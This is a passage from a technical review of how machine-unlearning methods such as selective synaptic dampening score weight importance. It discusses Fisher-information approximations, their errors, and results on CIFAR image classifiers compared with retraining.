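$$-\frac{\partial^2 \log p}{\partial w^2} = \left(\frac{\partial \log p}{\partial w}\right)^2 - \frac{1}{p}\,\frac{\partial^2 p}{\partial w^2}.$$

The first term on the right is the squared gradient, which the Fisher information averages. The second term averages to 0 over labels drawn from the model's own predictions, because the label probabilities add up to 1 and so their second derivatives add up to 0. The Fisher information therefore exactly equals the average curvature over labels drawn this way. The Hessian of the training loss uses the true labels instead, so the second term may remain.

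*Limitations of the Empirical Fisher Approximation for Natural Gradient Descent* (Kunstner, Balles and Hennig, 2019) explains when the Hessian and the Fisher information agree. For ordinary classification, and for regression with squared error, the Hessian equals the Fisher information plus a correction. The correction multiplies each example's residual, the gap between prediction and target, by the curvature of the network's output. It is zero if the model fits every example perfectly, or if the output is linear in the weights, as in the three-weight model of the previous section. It also averages out to roughly zero if the predicted probabilities match the true label frequencies and there is plenty of data.

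An importance score can be inaccurate even at a minimum of the loss. The examples' gradients average to zero there, but individual residuals can still be large. The average gradient on the forget set alone is usually not zero, so even a score based on the exact Hessian would omit the first-order term in the Taylor expansion of the forget-set loss.

Calculating the Hessian directly is difficult in a large model. *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* (Ataee and Triantafillou, 2026) estimated the diagonals of the Fisher and Hessian matrices before and after unlearning. In an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, three unlearning methods changed the Fisher scores on the forget text by less than 0.1%, but the Hessian estimates by more than 22%. The methods barely changed how well the model predicted that text, so most of the change in the Hessian estimates is probably noise from using only a few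 random probes.

### True labels and predicted labels

Many programs calculate the squared gradients with the true labels instead of labels drawn from the model's predictions. The result, called the empirical Fisher, can be very different from the Fisher calculated with drawn labels. For example, the network converts the correct label's raw score, or logit, into a probability $p$. With the true label, the squared gradient of the loss with respect to this logit is $(1-p)^2$. Averaging over labels drawn from the model's predictions gives $p(1-p)$, which is also the exact curvature of the loss with respect to the logit.

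| Probability of the correct label | Squared gradient, true label | Fisher value, model's predictions |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.9801 | 0.0099 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0.9 | 0.01 | 0.09 |
| 0.99 | 0.0001 | 0.0099 |
| 0.999 | 0.000001 | 0.000999 |

At a probability of 0.99 the empirical value is 99 times too small, and at 0.01 it is 99 times too large. The three-weight model is an extreme case because it fits all four of its examples exactly, so its empirical Fisher is zero for every weight, while the Fisher information is 5, 20 and 1. More data does not necessarily help. Kunstner and colleagues give examples of simple classifiers, trained to the minimum on many data points, whose empirical Fisher is badly wrong because the model's assumptions don't match the data. Those classifiers were at least 85% accurate, so good performance doesn't guarantee that the empirical Fisher is close to the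 Fisher information.

This is awkward for unlearning because the forget set is often text that the model has memorized, and stronger memorization makes it harder to select any weights. Suppose the model gives the right tokens a probability of 0.99 on the forget set and 0.9 on the retain set, and that a weight affects the logits equally on both. The ratio of its forget score to its retain score should be 1, but it is 0.11 when the scores use the model's own predictions and 0.01 when they use the true labels, as in the empirical Fisher. To pass a threshold of 10 under the empirical Fisher, a weight's squared effect on the logits would have to be a thousand times larger on the forget set than on the retain set.

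Within one dataset, the examples the model fits worst dominate the score. Wiest (2026), in *Improved Elastic Weight Consolidation as an Optimization Constraint for Continual Learning*, trained small networks to sort 512 points into two classes after flipping 5% of the labels. The flipped examples supplied 78% of the total empirical Fisher. Dividing each example's contribution by its squared output gradient, so that only the direction of the gradient counts, cut the flipped examples' share to 5.4%. A few mislabeled or garbled documents in a forget set could therefore determine much of the ranking. In continual learning, the correction raised accuracy by 2 percentage points on a sequence of image tasks but made little difference on a sequence of language tasks.

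Output-based scores have a different problem. Liu and Chang (2026), in *Elastic Weight Consolidation Done Right for Continual Learning*, point out that in Memory Aware Synapses a large negative logit counts as much as a large positive one. If three labels have logits of 2, 0 and −10, the weights behind the third logit get five times the importance of those behind the first, other things being equal, even though the third label has a probability of about 0.0005%. An unlearning method using this score could make much of its edit to weights that only make an already unlikely answer less likely.

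#### Squaring before or after averaging

Programming convenience introduces a further approximation. Computing the Fisher information requires squaring each example's gradient and then averaging, but standard software returns only the combined gradient of a batch. *On the Computation of the Fisher Information in Continual Learning* (van de Ven, 2025) finds that popular continual-learning libraries square this combined gradient. Positive and negative gradients therefore cancel before the squaring, which squaring each one first would prevent.

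Lanyon, Finke and colleagues (2025), in *On the Importance of Multiple Training Seeds for Evaluating Machine Unlearning*, found the same shortcut in the original code for Foster and colleagues' method. Averaging gradients over a batch before squaring them can change which weights the method selects. Suppose a weight's gradient is 1 on every forget example, and 1 or −1 with equal chance on every retain example. Both scores should be 1. With random batches of 64, the shortcut leaves the forget score at 1 but lowers the retain score to about 1/64. The forget score is then about 64 times the retain score, so the weight passes a threshold of 10. In this case, the weight is selected because its gradient has a consistent direction on the forget examples, even though the model is equally sensitive to it on both sets.

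Lanyon and colleagues corrected the Fisher score calculation but kept the old thresholds. They report that the results came closer to those of retrained models, but forgetting became less consistent. Across 75 separately trained image classifiers, accuracy on a forgotten class hardly varied with the old code but had a standard deviation of around 21 percentage points with the corrected code. A threshold tuned for one version of the Fisher score probably does not work for another.

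### What the diagonal omits

The diagonal has only one number per weight, so it doesn't show how weights interact. For example, suppose a model has two weights, $a$ and $b$, and the output $y = (a+b)x$. If the input is 1, the target is 2, and the loss is half the squared error, then the curvature is 1 for each weight and the interaction between them is also 1.

| Weights | Delete $a$ only | Delete $b$ only | Delete both: sum of diagonal estimates | Delete both: true cost |
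|---|---|---|---|---|
| $a=1$, $b=1$ | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 2 |
| $a=3$, $b=-1$ | 4.5 | 0.5 | 5 | 2 |

In both cases the missing amount is the interaction term, $H_{12}ab$, which is 1 in the first row and −3 in the second. The effect of deleting $b$ therefore depends on whether $a$ is still present. When $a=3$ and $b=-1$, deleting $b$ alone raises the loss by 0.5, but deleting it after $a$ lowers the loss from 4.5 to 2. In *The Combinatorial Brain Surgeon*, Yu, Serra and colleagues (2022) present a pruning method that accounts for these interactions. It starts with a set of weights to delete and repeatedly swaps members in and out, estimating how deleting each weight would affect the loss given the rest of the set. They suspect that elaborate pruning scores so often fail to beat deleting the smallest weights because they ignore these interactions.

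Small interactions can add up because there are so many pairs. Suppose a method deletes 1,000 weights, each with a value of 1 and a curvature of 1, and every pair has an interaction of only 0.01. The diagonal estimate is 500, but the 499,500 pairs add another 4,995, about ten times as much. If the interactions had random signs, they would nearly cancel and the diagonal estimate would be fairly accurate. Unlearning methods pick weights that serve the same task, so their interactions may be more likely to share a sign than those of randomly selected weights.

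#### Redundancy and backups

Interactions also explain how necessary knowledge can seem to depend on no particular weight. In the first row of the table, if we delete $a$ and let $b$ adapt, $b$ rises to 2 and the loss returns to zero. The same happens with $a$ if we delete $b$. The Optimal Brain Surgeon score allows for this adaptation, so it is zero for both weights, even though the model can't produce the answer without at least one of them.

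Importance scores can miss a backup weight even when nothing adapts. Suppose the output is the larger of $a$ and $b$, with $a=2$, $b=1.9$ and a target of 2. A small change in $b$ has no effect, so every gradient-based score for $b$ is zero. Deleting the high-scoring weight $a$ raises the loss by only 0.005, because the output falls only to 1.9. Deleting both raises it by 2. An unlearning method that computes its scores once would delete $a$, leave $b$, and hardly change the output.

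Language models do show something like this. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) is named for a pattern in which removing some attention heads (the parallel units of an attention layer) makes others more important. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) finds partial, noisy compensation of this kind in the later layers of many models. Measuring a component's importance by deleting it can therefore give too low a figure.

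Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that much of this compensation comes from units that oppose the main signal all the time, which they call counterweights, rather than from backups that switch on when the signal is lost. If a main unit adds 10 to an answer's score and a counterweight responds by subtracting 3, deleting the main unit also removes the subtraction, so the score falls by 7 instead of 10. To test this, they weakened the main signal by degrees in four language models that were judging statements true or false. A counterweight should respond in proportion to the signal, whereas a backup should do nothing until the signal falls below some level. Of 81 downstream units and directions, 68 had a reliable straight-line response, and 52 of those were counterweights. Lines fitted to three signal strengths also predicted the response at intermediate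 strengths fairly well.

A gradient sums the effects along every path from a unit to the output, so it includes the counterweight and gives the net effect of 7. It misses a true backup, which has no effect until something else fails. Ahmad and colleagues' results are somewhat reassuring for gradient-based scores, but they come from only one kind of task and one well-studied circuit in GPT-2 Small, a much older model.

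### From a small change to a deletion

Even a perfect measure of curvature describes the loss only near the current weights. Suppose a classifier has two labels and a single weight, with logit $wx$. With $x=1$ and $w=4.6$, the correct label has a probability of 0.99. Deleting the weight makes both labels equally likely and raises the loss by 0.68. The Optimal Brain Damage formula, using the exact curvature of 0.0099, predicts a rise of only 0.10. Using the empirical Fisher instead of the curvature lowers the prediction to 0.001. The loss is nearly flat where the model is confident, and an estimate made there doesn't account for the steep part further away.

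The Fisher information alone also ignores how far a deletion moves the weight. Deleting a weight of 0.01 with a Fisher score of 100 raises the loss by an estimated $\tfrac12\times100\times0.01^2 = 0.005$. Deleting a weight of 2 with a Fisher score of 1 raises it by an estimated 2, which is 400 times as much even though the score is 100 times lower. An unlearning method that selects the first weight wastes the edit, so the number of selected weights is a poor measure of how much knowledge they carry.

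One remedy is to take smaller steps. *Revisiting Loss Modelling for Unstructured Pruning* (2020) reports that linear and quadratic estimates of the loss work better when pruning is done in stages or when the method limits the size of each step. An unlearning method could likewise dampen its weights a little, recalculate the scores and repeat, which would also reveal a backup once it became active. Foster and colleagues' procedure instead makes the whole edit at once. The pruning study also found that preserving the loss well at the moment of pruning does not necessarily give a better network after further training.

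Averaging over a dataset also hides how a weight's sensitivity varies between examples. A weight with a squared gradient of 1 on one forget example in a thousand, and 0 on the rest, gets the same score as a weight with a squared gradient of 0.001 on all of them. The first weight may be essential for one fact, while the second may be slightly useful for everything. Wiest warns that a single average can conceal sensitivity that is confined to some inputs or spread over overlapping pathways.

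### Sensitivity without storage

Suppose a model uses one weight, $r$, to route a question to the right place and another, $v$, to supply the answer. The output is $y = r\,v\,x$, with $x=1$, $r=1$, $v=3$ and a correct answer of 3. A small increase in $r$ changes the output three times as much as the same increase in $v$. With squared error, the Fisher scores are therefore 9 for $r$ and 1 for $v$, so the routing weight ranks first. Deleting either weight reduces the output to 0, so ablation scores them equally.

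Other inputs can reveal the difference between deleting $r$ and deleting $v$. Suppose a rephrased question reaches the answer through another route, $s$, so that the output is $(r x_1 + s x_2)\,v$. A forget set that contains only the original wording gives $s$ a score of zero. Deleting $r$ then stops the model from answering the original question, but the rephrased one still gets the answer 3, whereas deleting $v$ removes the answer for both. Comparing the forget set with a retain set can make the problem worse. If retained questions also use $v$, its retain score rises and the method protects it, while $r$, which only the unwanted question uses, looks like an ideal target for deletion.

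Scores that multiply the gradient by the weight do not favor the route in this way, but they don't identify the answer either. In the example, both weights have a score of 3. Tanaka, Yamins and colleagues (2020), in *Pruning neural networks without any data by iteratively conserving synaptic flow*, prove a general version. Take a hidden unit with activation $h=\phi(z)$, where $z$ is the weighted sum of its inputs, and let $R$ be any quantity calculated from the network's output. If $\phi$ is a function such as ReLU, which sets negative values to zero and leaves positive ones alone, then $\phi(z)=\phi'(z)z$, and

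$$\sum_{\text{in}} w\,\frac{\partial R}{\partial w} \;=\; \frac{\partial R}{\partial h}\,\phi'(z)\,z \;=\; \frac{\partial R}{\partial h}\,h \;=\; \sum_{\text{out}} w\,\frac{\partial R}{\partial w}.$$

The incoming weights, which determine when the unit is active, always have the same total score as the outgoing weights, which make up its value vector. In a plain feed-forward network without bias terms, every layer also has the same total, so these totals cannot be used to tell which layer holds a fact. Individual weights can still have different scores. The result is exact only when the scores are summed with their signs and the network uses activation functions like ReLU. Many current language models use smoother functions, and unlearning methods usually square the gradient or take its absolute value. The theorem covers one natural family of scores and does not rule out finding stored knowledge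 with some other score.

Ataee and Triantafillou are similarly cautious about their own measurements. When unlearning changes the Fisher scores on a body of text, they take this as evidence of a structural change but "not proof that the underlying knowledge was removed".

### Why imperfect scores can still be useful

Comparing scores from two datasets removes some of these errors. In the example, changing $r=1$ and $v=3$ to $r=3$ and $v=1$ would leave the outputs exactly the same but change the Fisher scores from 9 and 1 to 1 and 9. Every ReLU unit can be rescaled in a similar way, so a raw Fisher score depends partly on how the weights happen to be scaled across layers. But rescaling multiplies a weight's forget and retain scores by the same factor, so the ratio used in selective dampening does not change and is in this respect better founded than either score alone.

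Errors due to the model's confidence also cancel if the model fits both datasets equally well. If it fits one better, but its confidence is fairly uniform within each dataset, the error multiplies every weight's ratio by about the same amount. A fixed threshold will then select too many or too few weights, but a method that takes the top 1% will still select the same ones. Errors due to interactions and routing do not cancel, because they vary from weight to weight.

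Evidence also suggests that importance scores can rank parameters usefully even when their magnitudes are far off. Van de Ven compared five ways of calculating the Fisher scores in Elastic Weight Consolidation, tuning the penalty strength separately for each. The tests split each of two image datasets into five two-class tasks.

| How the program calculates the score | Accuracy, MNIST digits | Accuracy, CIFAR-10 photographs |
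|---|---|---|
| Every possible label, all examples | 99.12% | 84.91% |
| Every possible label, 500 examples | 98.93% | 84.57% |
| One label drawn from the model's predictions | 99.12% | 83.77% |
| True label | 99.12% | 83.28% |
| True labels, squared after combining 128 examples | 99.11% | 83.38% |
| No penalty | 85.41% | 69.53% |

On the digits, the batched version needed a penalty orders of magnitude stronger than the exact one but was just as accurate. On the photographs, the exact calculation was better by about 1.5 percentage points, and even the crudest score beat no penalty by nearly 14 points. To save computation, Van de Ven recommends using fewer examples rather than a cruder formula. *Fishers for Free?* (2025) replaces the Fisher scores with squared gradients left over from training. After rescaling, these also worked significantly better than an equal penalty on every weight, so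 the differences between weights must carry information. These results all come from continual learning, though, so they are only weak evidence that the highest-scoring weights are safe to delete.

Singh and Alistarh (2020), in *WoodFisher*, defend the empirical Fisher more directly. In small image networks, they found that it had much the same pattern as the Hessian and differed mainly in scale, even early in training. They dispute Kunstner and colleagues' argument that it vanishes in well-trained networks, because the gradients of individual examples did not vanish in their experiments. It also gave close predictions of the loss when they deleted half the weights in each of three layers of a larger network. But their method uses interactions between weights, which most unlearning scores leave out, and they found that keeping only the diagonal could be "surprisingly inaccurate".

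## Experiments on image classifiers, compared with retraining

Image classifiers are small enough to retrain from scratch, so researchers can compare an edited network with one trained without the deleted images. Most experiments use CIFAR, a family of datasets made up of tiny photographs. CIFAR-100 has 100 classes, such as rockets and mushrooms, and CIFAR-20 has the same photographs grouped into 20 broader classes, such as vehicles. CIFAR-10 is a separate set with ten classes. The usual networks are ResNet-18, a convolutional network with 11 million weights, and a Vision Transformer with 85 million.

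How much a retrained network forgets depends on the deleted images and the labels. A network retrained without the rocket class never predicts "rocket", so its accuracy on rockets is zero. With broader labels, a network trained without rocket pictures may still classify a rocket as a vehicle, because it was trained on other vehicles. If the deleted images are 100 photographs picked at random, the retrained network will still classify most of them correctly. An edit that aims to match retraining may therefore need to reduce accuracy on the deleted images only slightly.

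### From noise to dampening

Fisher Forgetting, which Golatkar, Achille and Soatto introduced in 2020, adds random noise to the weights, with more noise for weights that are more important to the forget set relative to the retain set. In principle this scrambles the weights specific to the forget set and barely moves the others. But the method has no threshold, so it changes the whole network, and small random errors in 11 million weights can add up.

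Foster and colleagues compared Fisher Forgetting with retraining and with their own method, selective synaptic dampening (SSD). The table gives their results for removing the rocket class from a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-100. The last column is the share of rocket pictures that a membership inference attack labels as training data.

| Network | Accuracy on retained classes | Accuracy on rockets | Labeled as training data |
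|---|---|---|---|
| Untouched | 76.27% | 80.90% | 93.40% |
| Retrained | 72.83% | 0% | 1.04% |
| Fisher Forgetting | 1.18% | 0% | 0% |
| SSD | 74.54% | 0% | 2.20% |

Random guessing among 99 classes would score about 1%, so Fisher Forgetting left retained accuracy close to chance, as it did in three other tests. Weaker noise might have done less harm, but the method took about eight hours on this task, while retraining took 30 minutes, so it has little practical use even if it works. The SSD run took two minutes, mostly spent loading and evaluating the network.

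SSD changed only 1.7% of the weights to remove the rocket class. For ResNet-18 on the CIFAR datasets, Foster and colleagues used the settings from the earlier worked example, $\alpha = 10$ and $\lambda = 1$. At these settings, every selected weight loses over 90% of its value, and a weight with a ratio of 25 keeps 4%. A weight with a ratio just below 10 is unchanged, so the amount of dampening jumps at the threshold. The table gives the limit for each of their settings.

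| Network and task | $\alpha$ | $\lambda$ | Most a selected weight can keep |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, CIFAR | 10 | 1 | 10% |
| Vision Transformer, whole classes | 5 | 1 | 20% |
| Vision Transformer, parts of classes | 25 | 1 | 4% |
| ResNet-18, faces | 50 | 0.1 | 0.2% |

With the settings used for faces, dampening is effectively pruning. The results therefore mainly test how well SSD selects weights, and are weak evidence that gradual dampening works better than deletion.

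The threshold is also stricter than it looks for large deletions, because the overall score includes the forget set. With per-example averages and a forget set that makes up a share $s$ of the data, the selection rule becomes

$$\frac{I_f}{I_r} > \frac{\alpha(1-s)}{1-\alpha s},$$

which is harder to satisfy the larger the forget set is.

| Forget set | Share of the data | Highest possible ratio to the overall score | Ratio to the retain score needed when $\alpha = 10$ |
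|---|---|---|---|
| One CIFAR-100 class | 1% | 100 | 11 |
| One CIFAR-20 class | 5% | 20 | 19 |
| One CIFAR-10 class | 10% | 10 | No weight qualifies |

Foster and colleagues' original code can avoid this limit because of the batch-squaring shortcut described earlier. If the forget set is 5% of the data, the weight in that example, which matters equally to both sets, would have a ratio of about 55 instead of 1. The original results are therefore evidence about the code, and the published formula may select different weights.

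### Removing whole classes

In the rocket test, the retrained network's retained accuracy was 3.4 points below the untouched network's, even though it had one class fewer to tell apart, so its training probably went less well. SSD's higher retained accuracy therefore does not show that it is better than retraining. With a Vision Transformer, retraining scored highest at 90.07%, compared with 88.90% for SSD and 88.88% for the untouched network. SSD's own effects on the ResNet-18 are more informative. It lowered retained accuracy by only 1.7 points and reduced the attack's success rate on rockets almost to the retrained network's level.

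These numbers are somewhat optimistic because Foster and colleagues chose $\alpha$ and $\lambda$ by an automated search on two classes, the CIFAR rockets and one of the broad vehicle classes, and then included both in the evaluation. The classes left out of the search are a fairer test. Foster and colleagues removed four other classes from the CIFAR-100 ResNet-18, and for three of them (lamps, mushrooms and sea) the same settings gave complete forgetting, with retained accuracy between 73.56% and 76.08%.

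The fourth was babies, and removing them cut retained accuracy from 76.38% to 44.05%. Raising $\alpha$ from 10 to 20 brought it back to 72.98% and still removed the class completely. But detecting the damage requires testing on retained images, so a user who has discarded the training data, as SSD allows, would still have to keep at least a small test set.

SSD sometimes removed too little from the Vision Transformer. Accuracy remained at 36.89% on lamps in CIFAR-100 and 53.53% on electrical devices in CIFAR-20, where a retrained network scores zero. An evaluation using only the membership attack would not have detected this, because the attack labeled only 0.40% of the lamps and 1.32% of the devices as training data, lower shares than for the retrained networks.

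On a dataset of 105 celebrities' faces, SSD lowered accuracy on the deleted person from 97.84% to zero and accuracy on the others from 98.52% to 98.42%, averaged over five removals. Faces needed a higher threshold, which Foster and colleagues attribute to the greater similarity between classes. They warn that SSD has no step for repairing damage, so accuracy on the remaining data will eventually fall if removal requests continue.

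#### Repeating the test on other networks

Foster and colleagues report a spread of ±0.00 for SSD's class results on CIFAR. They treat the method as deterministic and ran it on a single trained network, so the zero doesn't show how SSD would do on another network with the same design and data. Lanyon and colleagues tested SSD on 75 ResNet-18 networks per dataset, each trained from a different random start. The table gives the typical standard deviation between networks, in percentage points, when removing a class from CIFAR-20 or CIFAR-100. It includes the loss-free version of SSD, which uses the output-based Memory Aware Synapses score.

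| Method | Accuracy on the forgotten class | Accuracy on retained classes |
|---|---|---|
| SSD, original code | 0.3 | 11.0 |
| SSD, corrected code | 21.3 | 9.6 |
| Loss-free SSD, original code | 0 | 3.3 |
| Loss-free SSD, corrected code | 0 | 0.2 |

A spread of 10 points in retained accuracy is large for a method promoted as protecting the retained classes. The figures are square roots of variances averaged over classes, and the variances differed greatly between classes, so a few difficult classes may account for much of the spread. The original code was also nondeterministic. It squares the gradient of each batch, so the scores depend on which images share a batch, and repeating the edit on the same network changed retained accuracy by about 6 points.

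The corrected code removed the variation between repeats. The corrected code's inconsistent forgetting may come from the old threshold. With correct averages, a weight has to be 19 times as important to a CIFAR-20 class as to the other classes to meet that threshold, and some networks may have few such weights.

Loss-free SSD was much steadier, an advantage that the usual accuracy tables would not show. This may be because a well-trained network fits most of its examples closely, so their loss gradients shrink and a few badly fitted examples dominate, whereas the output gradient does not shrink in the same way.

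Lanyon and colleagues also worked out how many trained networks a reliable estimate needs. For a 95% confidence interval of width $W$, the number is about $(2\times1.96/W)^2\sigma^2$, where $\sigma^2$ is the variance between networks. Estimating forgetting to within half a point would take about 7,000 networks for the corrected SSD but only one for the corrected loss-free version. A comparison based on a single network can therefore easily rank two dampening methods wrongly.

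### Which layers do the forgetting

SSD applies the same threshold to every layer, but Cho, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *FiCABU*, found that the weights it selects cluster in the later layers of both ResNet-18 and the Vision Transformer. They were designing a chip that could run unlearning on a small device, such as a camera, and wanted to avoid unnecessary computation. Their version of SSD therefore starts at the last layer and works backwards. It checks accuracy on the forget set at certain layers and stops when that accuracy is no better than guessing.

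For most CIFAR-20 classes, this edit needed far less of the network. On ResNet-18, it took an average of 12.5% of the computation of ordinary SSD across all tested classes except rockets and mushrooms. Accuracy on the forgotten class fell to 0.86%, compared with 0.71% for SSD. Retained accuracy fell from 96.95% to 93.07%, compared with 92.28% for SSD. Cho and colleagues included only classes on which SSD already reduced accuracy to the level of guessing, so the comparison leaves out cases in which SSD forgets too little.

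With faces, the computation fell to 0.00137% of SSD's, so small that the edit must have stopped at the final layer. Accuracy on the deleted person still fell to zero, but the edit did not remove the underlying knowledge. A classifier's final layer only converts the network's internal description of an image into class scores, so editing only that layer leaves the description unchanged, including whatever distinguishes the deleted face from other faces. Anyone with access to the network could train a new final layer on that description.

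Hatami, Aalishah and Monosov (2026), in *Class Unlearning via Depth-Aware Removal of Forget-Specific Directions*, also argue that, in unlearning generally, suppression in the final layer can look like forgetting while evidence of the class remains in the deeper representations. Their method removes directions specific to the forgotten class from the network's representations at several depths, rather than scoring individual weights. They report less leftover class structure in the deep layers than with several earlier methods.

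Cho and colleagues also varied SSD's settings with depth, multiplying both $\alpha$ and $\lambda$ by a factor that is small near the output and large near the input. A factor of 0.5 lowers the threshold from 10 to 5, and a weight with a ratio of 25 keeps 2% of its value instead of 4%. A factor of 2 raises the threshold to 20, and the same weight keeps 8%. Because both constants change together, a selected weight can still keep at most 10% of its value at any depth, so the schedule mostly changes which weights SSD selects. Cho and colleagues report that it preserved retained accuracy better than uniform settings and forgot equally well.

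This finding may mean that features specific to one class are stored mostly in the later layers, as Cho and colleagues assume. But the later layers are also the easiest place to block an answer, wherever the features behind it are stored, which could also explain the finding. Accuracy after an edit is the same in both cases.

### Selecting weights and then training them

Several methods use an importance score to choose which weights to change but leave the size of each change to further training. SalUn, short for saliency unlearning, ranks weights by the size of their gradient on the forget set, then trains only the top-ranked ones. *Behavioral Guarantees for Proxy-Based Unlearning* (2026) credits it with state-of-the-art results in image classification and generation. Because SalUn ranks weights without SSD's comparison between the forget set and the retain set, it can select weights that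 the retained classes need, and the training has to protect them. Deletion by Example Localization, a 2025 method, resets the weights it ranks as most critical to the forget set and then fine-tunes them.

Vahedifar, Bozorgtabar and Zhang (2026), in *Learning with Unlearning*, treat shared weights as a separate problem. They calculate two Fisher scores for every weight, one on the retain set and one on the forget set, and divide each by a cutoff taken from the distribution of that score across the network. This puts the two scores on a common scale even if the network fits one set much better than the other. They then sort the weights into four groups:

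- Weights that matter mainly to the retain set stay frozen during the deletion.
- Weights that matter mainly to the forget set go back to random starting values.
- Weights that matter to both receive a modified form of gradient ascent.
- Weights below both cutoffs remain free for learning new tasks.

The modified ascent removes the part of the forget gradient that would affect retained performance. If $g_f$ and $g_r$ are the gradients on the forget and retain sets, the update follows

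$$g_f - \frac{g_f\cdot g_r}{\lVert g_r\rVert^2}\,g_r .$$

For example, with $g_f = (3, 1)$ and $g_r = (1, 0)$, the update direction is $(0, 1)$. A small step in that direction raises the forget loss and leaves the retain loss unchanged, but a large step may change the retain loss. A repair stage then trains the network to match its old answers on a small sample of retained data.

Only 0.06% of the weights mattered mainly to the forget set. Nearly 90% fell below both cutoffs, and even among the rest, fewer than one in a hundred was specific to the data to be deleted. Vahedifar and colleagues conclude that the knowledge to be removed rarely has its own weights. This fits the earlier evidence that unrelated tasks share weights, but the share was the same on three quite different datasets, which suggests that it depends partly on the cutoffs. The scores also use squared batch gradients, the same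 shortcut that distorted SSD's original code.

Their tests are harder on SSD than the 2023 ones. They chose each method's settings on validation data, subject to a limit on how far its performance could fall below a retrained network's. The table gives ResNet-18's accuracy on a deleted class, averaged over three runs. The third dataset contains touch and motion recordings from 20 people controlling a robot remotely.

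| Network | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Robot recordings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untouched | 93.9% | 72.3% | 71.3% |
| Retrained | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Fine-tuned on retained data only | 26.2% | 36.3% | 36.9% |
| SSD | 92.7% | 35.0% | 36.7% |
| SalUn | 22.1% | 29.0% | 38.1% |
| Vahedifar and colleagues' method | 3.7% | 0% | 0.1% |

On CIFAR-100 and the robot recordings, SSD forgot about as much as ordinary fine-tuning on the retained data, which does not locate any weights. SalUn was only slightly better on CIFAR-100 and slightly worse on the robot data. On CIFAR-10, SSD hardly changed the network. This may be because each class is a tenth of the data, so a threshold of 10 would select no weights if importance is averaged per example. The limit on lost performance may instead have ruled out strong settings because they damaged the retained classes. Results varied widely between runs, with a standard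 deviation of 18 points for SSD on CIFAR-100 and 38 for SalUn on CIFAR-10.

These numbers are hard to reconcile with the 2023 results, in which SSD made models completely forget four out of five CIFAR-100 classes with acceptable damage to the models. Differences in training and in the method for choosing settings probably explain part of the gap. SSD's success at forgetting whole classes depends on conditions that a user cannot check in advance. Vahedifar and colleagues' own method did much better, but it combines resetting, gradient ascent and repair, so its results don't show that resetting the selected weights alone would have been enough.

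### Removing part of a class

Networks retrained on CIFAR-20 without any pictures of babies can still recognize babies as people, because they learn what people look like from the remaining pictures of men, women, boys and girls. The table gives Foster and colleagues' accuracies for ResNet-18, where an answer is correct if it names the right broad class.

| Deleted part | Untouched | Retrained | SSD |
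|---|---|---|---|
| Rockets | 79.3% | 10.7% | 2.2% |
| Mushrooms | 72.2% | 10.5% | 0.8% |
| Lamps | 72.7% | 23.0% | 0% |
| Babies | 87.0% | 80.0% | 8.9% |
| Sea | 96.3% | 91.5% | 75.4% |

SSD forgot more than retraining in all five cases. The difference was largest for babies. A network trained without images of babies would usually recognize a baby as a person, but the edited network almost never did. Foster and colleagues warn against such results in general, because an attacker could notice that a network is strangely wrong about one kind of image and infer what its owner deleted. They call this the Streisand effect.

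The sea pictures show why such an edit is hard to judge, since the network should still recognize nearly all of them as natural scenes. On the ResNet-18, SSD lowered both accuracy and the membership attack's success rate too far. The attack's success rate fell to 21.8%, compared with 52.1% after retraining. On the Vision Transformer, accuracy was about right, at 97.1% compared with 95.1% after retraining, but SSD reduced the attack's success rate too little. The attack labeled 82.2% of the pictures as training data, compared with 88.4% before the edit and 66.0% after retraining. A method that aims for zero on both measures would end up even further from the retrained network's results.

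These errors suggest that SSD's scores, unlike retraining, do not distinguish between what the network learned only from pictures of babies and the features of babies that also identify other people. A weight may respond much more strongly to babies than to the average image and still help the network recognize babies as people. Deleting that weight removes an ability the network would have gained anyway from the retained pictures.

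Vahedifar and colleagues had the opposite problem when they deleted part of a CIFAR-100 class. With ResNet-18, their method left 74.3% accuracy on the deleted part, while retraining left 24.0%. They attribute this to the scores: a subclass and its parent class depend on nearly the same weights, so there are almost no weights to reset, and the ascent step can do little without harming the parent class. SalUn got closer to retraining, at 42.0%. SSD averaged 57.7%, with a standard deviation of 31 points across the three runs. Together with the 2023 results, this suggests that weight scores work poorly when the forget set shares most of its features with the retained data.

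### Removing individual images

When the goal is to forget individual images, accuracy may barely differ between a well-edited model and an unedited one. Foster and colleagues edited a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10 to forget 100 random photographs.

| Network | Accuracy on retained images | Accuracy on deleted images | Labeled as training data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untouched | 90.7% | 95.3% | 75.8% |
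| Retrained | 91.5% | 94.1% | 74.2% |
| SSD | 88.7% | 93.6% | 72.7% |

On the last two measures, SSD's results are close to the retrained network's, but the untouched network's are about as close, and its retained accuracy is closer. For the Vision Transformer, SSD lowered the membership attack's success rate from 90.8% to 85.5%, moving it away from the retrained network's 91.8%. These results are therefore no evidence that SSD removed anything specific to the 100 photographs.

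A more demanding test uses data on which deletion changes the network's accuracy. In Vahedifar and colleagues' CIFAR-100 experiments with a small convolutional network, the original network correctly classified 99.1% of the deleted images, while the retrained network classified 69.5% correctly. The researchers also used a stronger membership attack that tests each image separately. It trains 16 extra networks, half of them on a given image, and applies the unlearning method to all 16. It then checks which half is closer to the edited network in its confidence on that image. The attack scores 50 if it cannot distinguish the edited network from a retrained one, and 100 if it always can.

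| Network | Accuracy on deleted images | Attack score |
|---|---|---|
| Untouched | 99.1% | 81.6 |
| Retrained | 69.5% | 50 |
| SSD | 97.1% | 76.5 |
| SalUn | 74.8% | 89.5 |
| Vahedifar and colleagues' method | 95.6% | 55.1 |

SSD made little difference on either measure. SalUn came close to the retrained network's accuracy but was easier to distinguish from the retrained network than the untouched network was, presumably because its training left an unusual pattern of confidence on the deleted images. Vahedifar and colleagues' method had far too high an accuracy but an attack score close to chance. The ranking changes again when the attack is limited to 1% false accusations, where it identifies 22.2% of the deleted images for the untouched network, 16.8% for SSD and 3.0% for SalUn.

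No method came within 20 points of a chance score on the robot recordings. Each person has a distinctive way of moving the controls, so deleted recordings have no near-duplicates in the retained data. Vahedifar and colleagues point out that most unlearning methods were developed on datasets where near-duplicates are common. If a similar image remains, the retrained network behaves much like the original, so a weak edit can pass the comparison with it.

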